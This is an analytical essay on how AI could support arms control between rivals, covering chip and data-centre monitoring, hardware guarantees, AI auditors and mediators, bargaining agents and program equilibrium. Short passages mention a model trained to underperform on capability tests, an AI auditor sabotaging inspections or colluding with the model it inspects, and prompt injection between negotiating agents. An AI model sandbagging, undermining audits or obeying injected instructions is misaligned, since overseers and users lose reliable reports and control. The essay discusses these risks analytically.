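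Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cheater could stay below that size by splitting a training run across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run spread over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, each site using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. At the rate of improvement Scher and Thiergart cite, a run that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

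Waiting makes this part of verification harder. Chips sold before tracking begins add to the stock that inspectors must later find, and a violation requires fewer hidden chips as time passes. AI could help search shipping records and satellite images, but it would have to improve the search faster than the sites needed for a violation shrink.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

A second design, called a flexHEG, builds the inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, describes an AI chip that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that the processor uses to sign its statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

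The second processor could record how much computation its chip has contributed to a training run. Thousands of these processors could add up their records and sign a single statement, for example that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. The inspecting side would learn that the total was under the limit, but not the exact total, what data the developer used or how the model works.

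A flexHEG could also enforce the limit. The processor could stop a run that exceeds it, or block the chip unless the owner installs an approved update every three months. If a secret breach could quickly become decisive, this would be an advantage over inspection, because the inspecting side would not have to detect the breach and respond in time. Much would depend on who writes the updates, and Petrie and colleagues consider options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states.

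FlexHEGs can't reveal anything about chips that lack them, and they would cover only frontier systems. They are also better at measuring how much computation a developer used than at showing whether the resulting model is dangerous. A chip could confirm that a model scored below a threshold on a test of its abilities, but the developer might have trained the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

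Both sides would have to trust the processor, the enclosure and every factory that handled them. An open-source design would let each side look for flaws, but someone could still alter the hardware during manufacture. According to a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their network device so that the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

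Companies already sell a weaker technology similar to the flexHEG, called a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a chip that hides code and data even from the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant to AI governance, because the sealed area is on the AI chip itself. But attackers may be able to extract secrets from such areas by measuring power use or timing. The paper also cites a judgement that these environments can't yet verify workloads in detail unless someone looks at the customer's code or data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds the approach workable for smaller models now, but not yet for frontier systems. Full flexHEGs are further off. Scher and Thiergart estimated that building the security into AI chips themselves would take three to five years.

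### An AI auditor that reads everything and forgets it

The third design, the confidential monitoring that Forethought ranked last for feasibility, depends most on AI. Suppose A and B have agreed not to train models above a certain size, and A wants to check that B is complying. They first agree on a list of questions and the auditor's software. B then gives the auditor its code, training logs, contracts and internal messages. The auditor looks for contradictions, asks for anything that seems missing, and writes a report that answers the questions and lists any gaps. Both sides receive the report, and the operators delete B's data.

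Such an auditor could check things that chip records don't show, such as whether B's engineers followed a safety plan or whether managers discussed hiding a project. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar system that two countries could build together to test each other's models. It could run repeated experiments with direct access to a model, which neither country would let the other's staff do.

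The auditor sees only what B provides. If B supplies false records, the auditor may give a confident answer based on them. Chip counts would make this deception harder. A data centre with 1,000 registered chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the records must account for nearly all of them. If 3% are unexplained, the auditor can ask how the missing 21,600 chip-hours were used. Neither method is convincing by itself, since a chip count doesn't show how the chips were used, and records can leave out chips.

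The answers can also reveal secrets. If A can repeatedly ask whether a secret number is above or below a value of its choice, ten questions are enough to identify one number out of a thousand. The two sides would need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often A can ask them, which would make it harder for A to follow up a new suspicion.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI auditors would. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, they permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads and revealed almost nothing else about the permitted missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that independent experts could check such measurements against objective standards. AI has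 no equivalent measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. An AI auditor's report is a judgement, and a government that disliked it could call the auditor mistaken or biased.

Trust is the least mature part of this design. Models can already read and compare large collections of documents. But B writes much of what the auditor reads and could try to mislead it, and either side might suspect the other of having tampered with the model. Who supplies the auditor therefore matters as much as how well it reads. The auditor also needs sealed hardware that can prove which program it is running and that it has kept no copy of the data, which requires solving many of the same problems as the flexHEG. Companies with less at stake could use a simpler version sooner, in a secure room that both sides guard.

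### Did instruments bring the treaties, or did political will?

The claim that agreement will be easier later depends on the assumption that better instruments lead to more agreements. The Cold War provides some support for this. In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile forces at existing levels, but the Soviet Union rejected the inspections this required, and American officials privately disliked them too. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that followed did produce an agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers. But the 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States, so it had another reason to refuse.

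The ban on intermediate-range missiles is mixed evidence on whether better inspection tools make agreement easier. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. After 1985, American negotiators proposed access to a single production site and a sensor that would reveal only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor made the treaty safer to sign, but the negotiators designed it after both governments had begun to want a deal.

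Seismic monitoring shows that good instruments are not enough to bring a treaty into force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of 300 sensor stations that detects nuclear tests and has no known major failure. The treaty that would ban all such tests was still not on course to enter into force when Baker wrote.

Governments have also abandoned treaties they knew how to verify. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says more generally that the details of verification matter only once both sides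 are open to a deal. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

On this evidence, better AI inspectors would help rivals who already want an agreement but fear being cheated or spied on. The inspectors would do little to persuade a government to agree if it thinks it is winning the race.

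Baker adds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors at first concentrated on sites that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. The superpowers likewise tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range missiles, where more was at stake. The early systems gave officials legal powers and experience to build on, so Baker recommends starting an incomplete system for AI before anyone needs a strict one. He recognises that states may accept less intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because most still treat AI security as a lower priority.

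### What if the cheater has AI too?

AI could help a cheater forge records, look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, or find ways to train models with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart write that the most serious attacks security planners now consider involve about 1,000 skilled people working for years. They add that a state with AI systems as good as human experts might assign the equivalent of 100,000 people to the same task, and that many more states could attempt it.

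Inspectors could use the same AI tools as cheaters to search for forged records and to find flaws in their own equipment before cheaters do. They still may not keep up, because although they can update software quickly, a flaw in millions of installed chips may take years to fix. An AI auditor that had developed goals of its own might also sabotage the inspections.

A better response is to rely on things that are hard to fake. Even a very capable cheater needs chips, electricity and buildings, and a monitored site that inspectors have switched off cannot train a model. Cankaya and colleagues apply this principle by using passive optical parts that both sides can check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to remain impractical in the coming years. Even after that, they expect such factories to be easier to find than the small data centres they would supply.

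These physical limits help less as the number of chips needed for a dangerous system falls, and AI research done by AI could speed up that fall. Advanced enough AI might even invent a way to make chips without the present supply chain. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to try now to design verification that would withstand superintelligent AI.

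## Can AI negotiators find deals that people miss?

Rivals have to agree on terms before inspections can help. Suppose one government cares most about how long a limit on AI training lasts, and the other cares most about limiting how many of its sites inspectors may visit. Each gets 8 points for getting its way on its main concern and 2 for getting its way on the other issue. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. Negotiators miss such trades when they argue over one issue at a time or hide which issue matters most to them.

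AI systems could play two roles in a negotiation. An AI could be a mediator, a third party that hears the parties and proposes terms or acts for them. It could help people find common ground and leave the decision to them. Alternatively, each party could have its own AI agent to bargain for it.

### Helping people find common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain on small groups, usually of five people. Each group considered a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election, counting the predicted rankings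 as votes, and showed the group the drafts that did best. Members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked new drafts that took the criticisms into account. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, credit the simulated election with most of the system's success.

Tessler and colleagues trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would do against a professional.

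The process also brought people's views closer together. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side widens the gap by 40 points, so the effect is equivalent to about one such switch in every five groups. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that private mediation matters more than who performs it. The machine's clearest advantage was that it wrote a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

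The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, matching the minority's average size, and the weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. This could reassure a party that expects to be in the minority and worries that such a system would ignore it.

These groups had an easier task than rivals do, because endorsing a statement about the voting age required no sacrifice and nobody could gain by lying. Even so, when 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed Brexit, their positions did not change. A system that searches for wording everyone will endorse may also find wording that commits nobody to much, like "where appropriate" in the Paris Call. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* allows for a deeper objection.

 

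*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts an objection from a critic named Volpe. Volpe argues that Habermas never held that discussion should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the free exchange it is meant to support. The objection has less force for treaty negotiators, because they do want agreement.

Tessler and colleagues think their method could extend to hundreds of people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits the process however fast the mediator works. The paper proposes having AI representatives deliberate in people's place.

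### What later mediators achieved

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit in a study with real money at stake. The 879 participants held five-minute online discussions in groups of three, then divided a donation budget among charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where $7,200 went. Neither of the two AI facilitator styles raised agreement significantly compared with unaided discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found it inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal with one.

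The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, while participants reported more trust in the process. A mediator with similar influence over a treaty could move the terms towards one side without either side noticing.

AI may be more useful before a discussion than during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) ran an experiment with 391 small groups in which some people first talked through their views with a neutral chatbot. Their groups then scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups whose members had reflected alone or not at all, and the difference was largest in groups that disagreed. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes. Its system interviews each party privately and writes a report for the human mediator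 who will run the joint session.

Disputes are closer to what rivals face, because each side wants something from the other and may be angry. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, staged a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller refused, and each had posted a bad review of the other. In each pair, a person played the seller and an AI system played the buyer. Pairs had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

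The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One AI mediator proposed that the buyer keep the jersey for a partial refund while both sides updated their reviews. Sellers' negative emotion fell after the AI mediators' messages but not significantly after the human ones. The AI mediators may also have helped pairs find more valuable deals when their priorities differed, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with none and 58% with a human, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 164.

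*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a wartime project that used these methods with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. The software scored each statement partly by its support in the group that liked it least, so a statement with 70% and 65% support beat one with 95% and 40%. A language model condensed the best statements, experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. Every statement in the final set, which included joint demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on each side.

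This is impressive in the middle of a war, but the project had no control group, and its participants had already chosen to work for peace. They also had no power to carry out their demands. The process found what willing people on both sides could say together, which is useful preparation for a negotiation between governments.

### A mediator that hears both secrets

The mediators in the jersey dispute could see how much each side cared about each issue. Rivals have reason to withhold that information, because the other side may exploit it and a party that admits it would accept less will usually get less.

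Confidential mediation addresses the first reason. Both sides inspect and approve a language model and its instructions. The model then runs inside the kind of secure hardware that a confidential auditor would need. Each side submits its true position in encrypted form. The model looks for terms that both would accept and reports only whether a deal exists. The hardware then erases the positions.

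Suppose company A would pause a line of research for up to six months if inspectors could visit company B, and B would admit inspectors in return for a pause of at least three months. The model would report that a deal is possible. If A's limit were two months, it would report that no deal is possible, and neither company would learn how far apart they were, so a failed negotiation would harm them much less than it does now.

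Cryptographers already have methods that let parties compute a result from secret inputs without revealing those inputs to anyone. But the parties must write the exact formula in advance, which is hard if one of them wants an exemption for safety research and the other defines safety research differently. A language model can interpret such conditions and suggest a compromise. The parties then have to trust its judgement, though, and proving that a model is neutral is much harder than proving that a formula is correct.

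As with a confidential auditor, the parties must restrict the number of attempts, since repeated answers would reveal their limits. After a "yes", someone still has to choose between a pause of three months and one of six. If the model chooses, each side has a reason to mislead it.

### A limit that no mediator can escape

Economists have calculated the loss from this temptation in a simple case. A seller owns something worth *c* to them and *v* to a buyer. For rivals, *c* might be what a company would lose by pausing a project, and *v* what the pause is worth to its competitor. Each side knows only its own value and believes the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Some price would benefit both whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

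In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can find every such deal if taking part is voluntary, nobody subsidises the trade and both sides pursue their own interests. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a decision and a payment, so the theorem also covers AI mediators, however intelligent.

Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller what an item is worth to them and, if the buyer's figure is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. The buyer can then get a better price by understating its value, and the seller by overstating its own. In the standard solution to this game, a buyer with true value *v* reports 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with true value *c* reports 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the true values are 0.60 and 0.40, the buyer reports about 0.48 and the seller about 0.52. The mediator finds no deal, although a price of 0.50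 would have suited both. With these reports, trade happens only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

No other rules do better on average in this case. A party can pretend to be less eager, so it must earn at least as much by being honest. Let *d* = *v* − *c* be what a deal is worth to the two sides together. The profits needed to keep both sides honest average 1 − *d* per deal, but each deal supplies only *d*. The deals that go through must therefore be worth at least 1/2 on average. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average would be only 1/3. Rejecting all deals worth less than 1/4 raises the average to 1/2.

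If both sides knew everything, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs with no worthwhile deal as zero. The best mechanism achieves 9/64, about 84% of that. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable.

The theorem applies when the parties are unsure whether there is anything to gain from a deal. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below 0.5 and the buyer's is above it, they can always trade at a fixed price of 0.5. Similarly, if rivals both know that a race would be disastrous, their private information need not prevent a deal. A deal is harder to reach when a government may or may not believe it is winning.

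AI tools could help by changing the theorem's assumptions, for example by verifying what the parties report. If an auditor proved both values, the mediator could split the gain. If it proved only the seller's, the mediator could set the price at *c*, and every worthwhile deal would go through. But the seller would make no profit, so it would have little reason to admit the auditor. Auditors also can't check everything that matters. They can estimate the revenue a company would lose in a pause, but no document reliably shows how much its leaders want to win.

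Repeated dealings help because a mediator can compare a party's claims with its record. A company that says every proposed limit would ruin it will lose credibility once it has survived one. But repeated dealings can also make parties more guarded, since admitting flexibility now may weaken their position in the next round.

A third approach is to bargain over many issues together. With 20 similar issues, a mediator could let each side call only ten important. A party that exaggerated the importance of a minor issue would then use up a claim it needs for a major one. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that, with such rules, the loss from private information shrinks towards zero as the number of independent issues grows. AI could make such large packages manageable. But agreements to limit AI may still depend on two or three issues that outweigh all the others.

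An outsider could also pay a subsidy so that the missing deals happen. In the example, the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6 per pair, which is as much as all the deals are worth.

People don't always exaggerate as skilfully as the theory assumes, and AI agents may not either. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put two language models in an auction whose rules make honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but was exact only once. So rules that reward honesty don't guarantee that agents will be honest. As agents get better at strategy, they may also get better at exploiting mechanisms that reward exaggeration.

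### Agents that bargain for their users

The largest test of bargaining agents was a round-robin tournament that produced about 120,000 negotiations. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, and each negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The chair sale was only about price, while the lease and the job offer involved several issues, so agents could trade concessions on one issue for gains on another.

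The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall, because failed talks earned nothing. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. Human negotiators face much the same tradeoff between reaching a deal and getting good terms.

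Some tactics had no human equivalent. One was prompt injection, in which an agent slips instructions for the other side's agent into its messages. A person can ignore such instructions, but an agent that obeys them might reveal its user's limits or accept terrible terms. This risk alone is a reason to keep current agents out of sensitive negotiations.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators with real goods instead of invented ones. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and haggled without checking back with them. In the market whose deals were honored, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had bought him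 a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

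The people who lost out barely noticed, and rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. People can't easily spot a bad bargain without seeing what a better agent would have achieved. If such gaps appear in more important negotiations, parties with better agents could have more power than the others.

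In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Instructions mattered a great deal in the 2025 competition, but the competitors all used one model and spent days refining their instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees gave theirs in interviews of less than ten minutes. Good instructions may determine which agent does better when the models are equal, but they may not make up for a weaker model.

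Specialised programs can negotiate better than general-purpose language models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggled over prices, and compared nine language models with specialised negotiating programs. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. These models were relatively small and far behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models can do.

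One specialised program in the tournament had learned to bargain in isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it found a partner 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce and rival carriers competed for them. A negotiator that does well in one-to-one tests can therefore fail when several parties compete for the same partner, as states often do when they form alliances.

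### From used bicycles to treaties

A bad deal for a bicycle costs a few dollars, and the buyer can inspect it before paying. Anthropic's employees also worked together, so they could expect one another to hand over the goods. Rival states can't count on that, and binding agents to their promises is a separate problem from finding terms.

Counting agreements is a poor way to judge a negotiator, because a deal can disappoint after everyone has signed. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), AI agents represent six imaginary countries that bargain over tariffs and shares of trade. The simulation then carries out the agreements, which can reveal that an exporter promised more than it can produce or that a concession to one partner squeezes out another. A language model with simple instructions reached agreement in 75% of its negotiations, but its country scored only 57.1 out of 100 on an index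 of economic health. An agent that studied the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8.

Feedback of this kind is scarce in diplomacy, where a treaty's effects may take years to appear and nobody can see what would have happened without it. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, add that governments pursue several goals at once, such as security, legitimacy and their own political survival, and that treaties must get past legislatures and bureaucracies. An agent can't maximise a government's score if the ministries disagree about what counts as success. States also deliberately misrepresent the facts. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 papers and found only 12 that tested AI on foreign-policy tasks or close substitutes.

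They recommend testing AI on small, well-defined parts of diplomatic work and leaving people to put the parts together. The experiments support that approach. AI already seems to do well at searching hundreds of possible packages for trades between issues, and negotiators can check a proposed package before they accept it. They have no comparable way to check an AI's judgment about what a country's priorities should be or how far to trust a rival.

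Hard bargaining could also backfire in a treaty. If a state's agent wins lopsided terms, the other state has more reason to cheat, so the agreement needs closer monitoring. Someone who gets an extra $27 for a bicycle doesn't have this problem, because the deal is finished once the buyer pays.

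## Can AI make promises more credible?

Two rivals can agree on terms and inspect each other thoroughly but still be unable to rely on the deal. In the two-rival example, A deters B from cheating by going back to racing whenever it catches B. That works only while A's response can still hurt B. If B has built an AI system that lets it dominate A, A could do nothing about the breach even if inspectors reported it on the first day.

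This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it can rule out a fair deal. Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 10 a year for three years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all 30 and loses 2 from the war whoever wins, so each expects 13. Sharing equally would give each 15. But from the second year A will be strong enough to take everything. Even if A hands over the whole first year's prize, B gets only 10, so B does better to fight now.

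No court could hold A to a promise about the later years. AI might partly make up for this by allowing promises that are executed automatically, or penalties that nobody can cancel.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) asked what happens when players leave a decision to computer programs that can read one another's code before acting. He considered a program that compares the other player's program with itself, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

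If both rivals submit this program, they both restrain and get 3 each under the payoffs in the earlier table. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the difference and races, so A gets 1 if its new program races and 0 if it restrains. The same is true for B, so neither gains by switching programs, and restraint is stable even if the rivals play only once. Tennenholtz called this kind of stable outcome a program equilibrium.

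The size of the prize for cheating no longer affects A's choice. A can get the prize of 5 only by racing while B restrains, and B's program never restrains when the other program differs from it. The same would be true of a prize of 41, which would require inspectors to catch 19 cheaters in 20.

But readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both sides submit programs that always race, neither gains by changing only its own program, so that outcome is stable too. Many unequal deals are also stable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it, which is 1 in this example. For instance, A's program might choose restraint 60% of the time and B's all the time, with both set to race if either side submits a different program. A would average 3.8 and B 1.8, but B would get no more than 1 by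 changing its program. The rivals therefore still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

### Beyond exact copies

One extra space would make the two programs differ, and both sides would race. Caspar Oesterheld gives another example in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One programmer writes "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule, but they don't match. Two governments could agree on a short text in advance, but they would struggle to build identical copies of large systems.

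One solution is to replace matching with proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program that cooperates only if it can prove, in a proof of limited length, that its opponent will too. Otherwise it defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

What two such programs do when they meet is harder to see, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gives the answer. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The programs can prove this from their code, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that both will cooperate. They therefore cooperate, as long as they search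 through long enough proofs.

The same logic can produce a bad outcome. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more generous, but two such programs defect against each other, because "both programs defect" is now the statement that makes itself provable. Critch and colleagues argue that game theory is still poorly equipped to predict such encounters.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. A program could run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program avoids the loop by cooperating outright with a small probability, say 5%, and simulating its opponent the rest of the time. Two such programs run 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating. Each level then copies that choice, so both cooperate.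 In the two-rival example, an opponent that always races would get 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the others, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for restraint.

Simulation has the advantage of treating programs that behave identically in the same way, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, so a stray space in the code does no harm. The two sides don't have to choose the same method, because proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

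### From short programs to AI systems

These results assume that each side can see the procedure that actually makes the other's decisions. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can yet use them to prove how the model will act in a new situation. Oesterheld himself questions whether such proofs are possible for many practical programs. Simulation is less demanding than proof, but A would need to run B's model, which is one of the things B most wants to keep secret.

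B must also prove that the system it disclosed is the one it is running, and that it cannot secretly replace that system after A commits. The secure hardware designed for inspections could help with both. Finally, the system must control the decision, because if a president can overrule it, A has to judge the president as well as the code.

Oesterheld suggests that constitutions and standing policies, such as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists, already work a little like published code. A rival can read them and predict what the government will do. But governments can amend or ignore their laws, which is the problem code was supposed to solve.

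A short program could meet these conditions more easily than a whole AI system. Two states might install the same program on sealed processors, such as flexHEGs, that control their AI chips. The program would keep training below a limit as long as the other side's processors certified that they were doing the same. Experts from both countries could read every line of the program, but the promise would still be subject to the hardware's limits.

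Rivals are more likely to see part of each other's systems than all or nothing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In its experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation stable. It also led to more cooperation when successful programs replaced unsuccessful ones in a population. Partial disclosure may therefore still be useful to rivals.

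Duclaux and colleagues, however, see this cooperation as a danger because they are concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another. An AI auditor that knows a lot about the model it inspects might more easily collude with it against the people relying on the audit.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

Promises can also be credible because breaking them would leave the promiser worse off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions two ways institutions make cooperation possible in a single encounter. They can add outside incentives that change the payoffs, or make a conditional promise binding. Legal contracts are conditional promises, since each party agrees to do its part if the other does.

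Such promises can also harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. No seller can then win customers by undercutting the rest, so they can all charge the monopoly price.

Rivals without a court could use escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit from each side and keeps it if that side breaks the agreement. Suppose inspectors catch only a quarter of breaches. In the two-rival example, a cheater then expects a payoff of 4, compared with 3 from honesty. If a cheater who is caught also loses a deposit worth 4, the expected payoff from cheating falls to 3, so cheating has no advantage. An AI adjudicator of the kind Forethought describes could decide what happens to the deposit. Krier suggests automated escrow for agreements that are worth too little to enforce in the usual way.

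A power shift means escrow requires a much larger deposit, because the rival's response no longer helps deter cheating. Even if inspectors catch every breach, a prize of 5 requires a deposit of 2, and a prize of 41 requires a deposit of 38, which is 19 times what each side gains from the agreement. The third party must also be able to keep the money when a great power demands it back.

### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

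The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly argues that people who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. This is his objection to a political version of Coase's theorem, which holds that if bargaining were costless, people would agree on efficient policies however power was distributed. Suppose a ruler invites investors to build a factory that costs 6 and will be worth 10, and promises to take only 2 in tax. Once it is built, the ruler can seize it. The investors foresee this and don't build, so neither side gains.

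Krier offers two remedies. If AI agents negotiate openly and leave public records, everyone can see what a ruler has taken, which makes taking it politically riskier. Governments could also automate auditing, public spending oversight and dispute settlement, which would strengthen the institutions that constrain rulers.

Both remedies work only if someone can punish the ruler. If the ruler would gain 10 by seizing the factory but lose 12 in votes and future investment if exposed, better records could prevent the seizure. A ruler who faces no real election and needs no more investors may not care about exposure, and can switch off the automated auditor or change its rules. Krier's tools would therefore make existing courts and parliaments more effective, but they would not create a check on power where none exists, as is the case between rival states.

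A laboratory experiment described in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the less ambitious part of Krier's case. Commitment problems led to worse outcomes, and players did better when they had more ways to commit, even when one player had more than the other. An imperfect set of commitment tools could therefore still be useful. But the rules of a laboratory game can make a promise binding, while a sovereign ruler's promises have no such backing.

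### Could a leading state promise not to abuse its AI?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an especially hard case, in which the United States is about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Some people claim that such AI would let the United States dominate every other country indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can be sure of this, but they worry that a rival might start a war to prevent it. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

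Two changes would weaken such a promise. The country's power would grow, so penalties that seem severe today might later seem trivial. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders might take over or the current ones might become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by abusing its advantage. If the penalty for breaking a promise not to do so is 20, it will make the promise, wait until it is dominant, and then break it for a net gain of 80. Only a penalty of at least 100 would stop it. Damage to its reputation probably won't be that large a penalty. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that dominated them.

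Spending money in advance to show good faith works even less well. A peaceful government might pay 20 to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would pay at least as readily, because peace gives it time to become dominant. A rival therefore can't learn from the payment which kind of government it faces.

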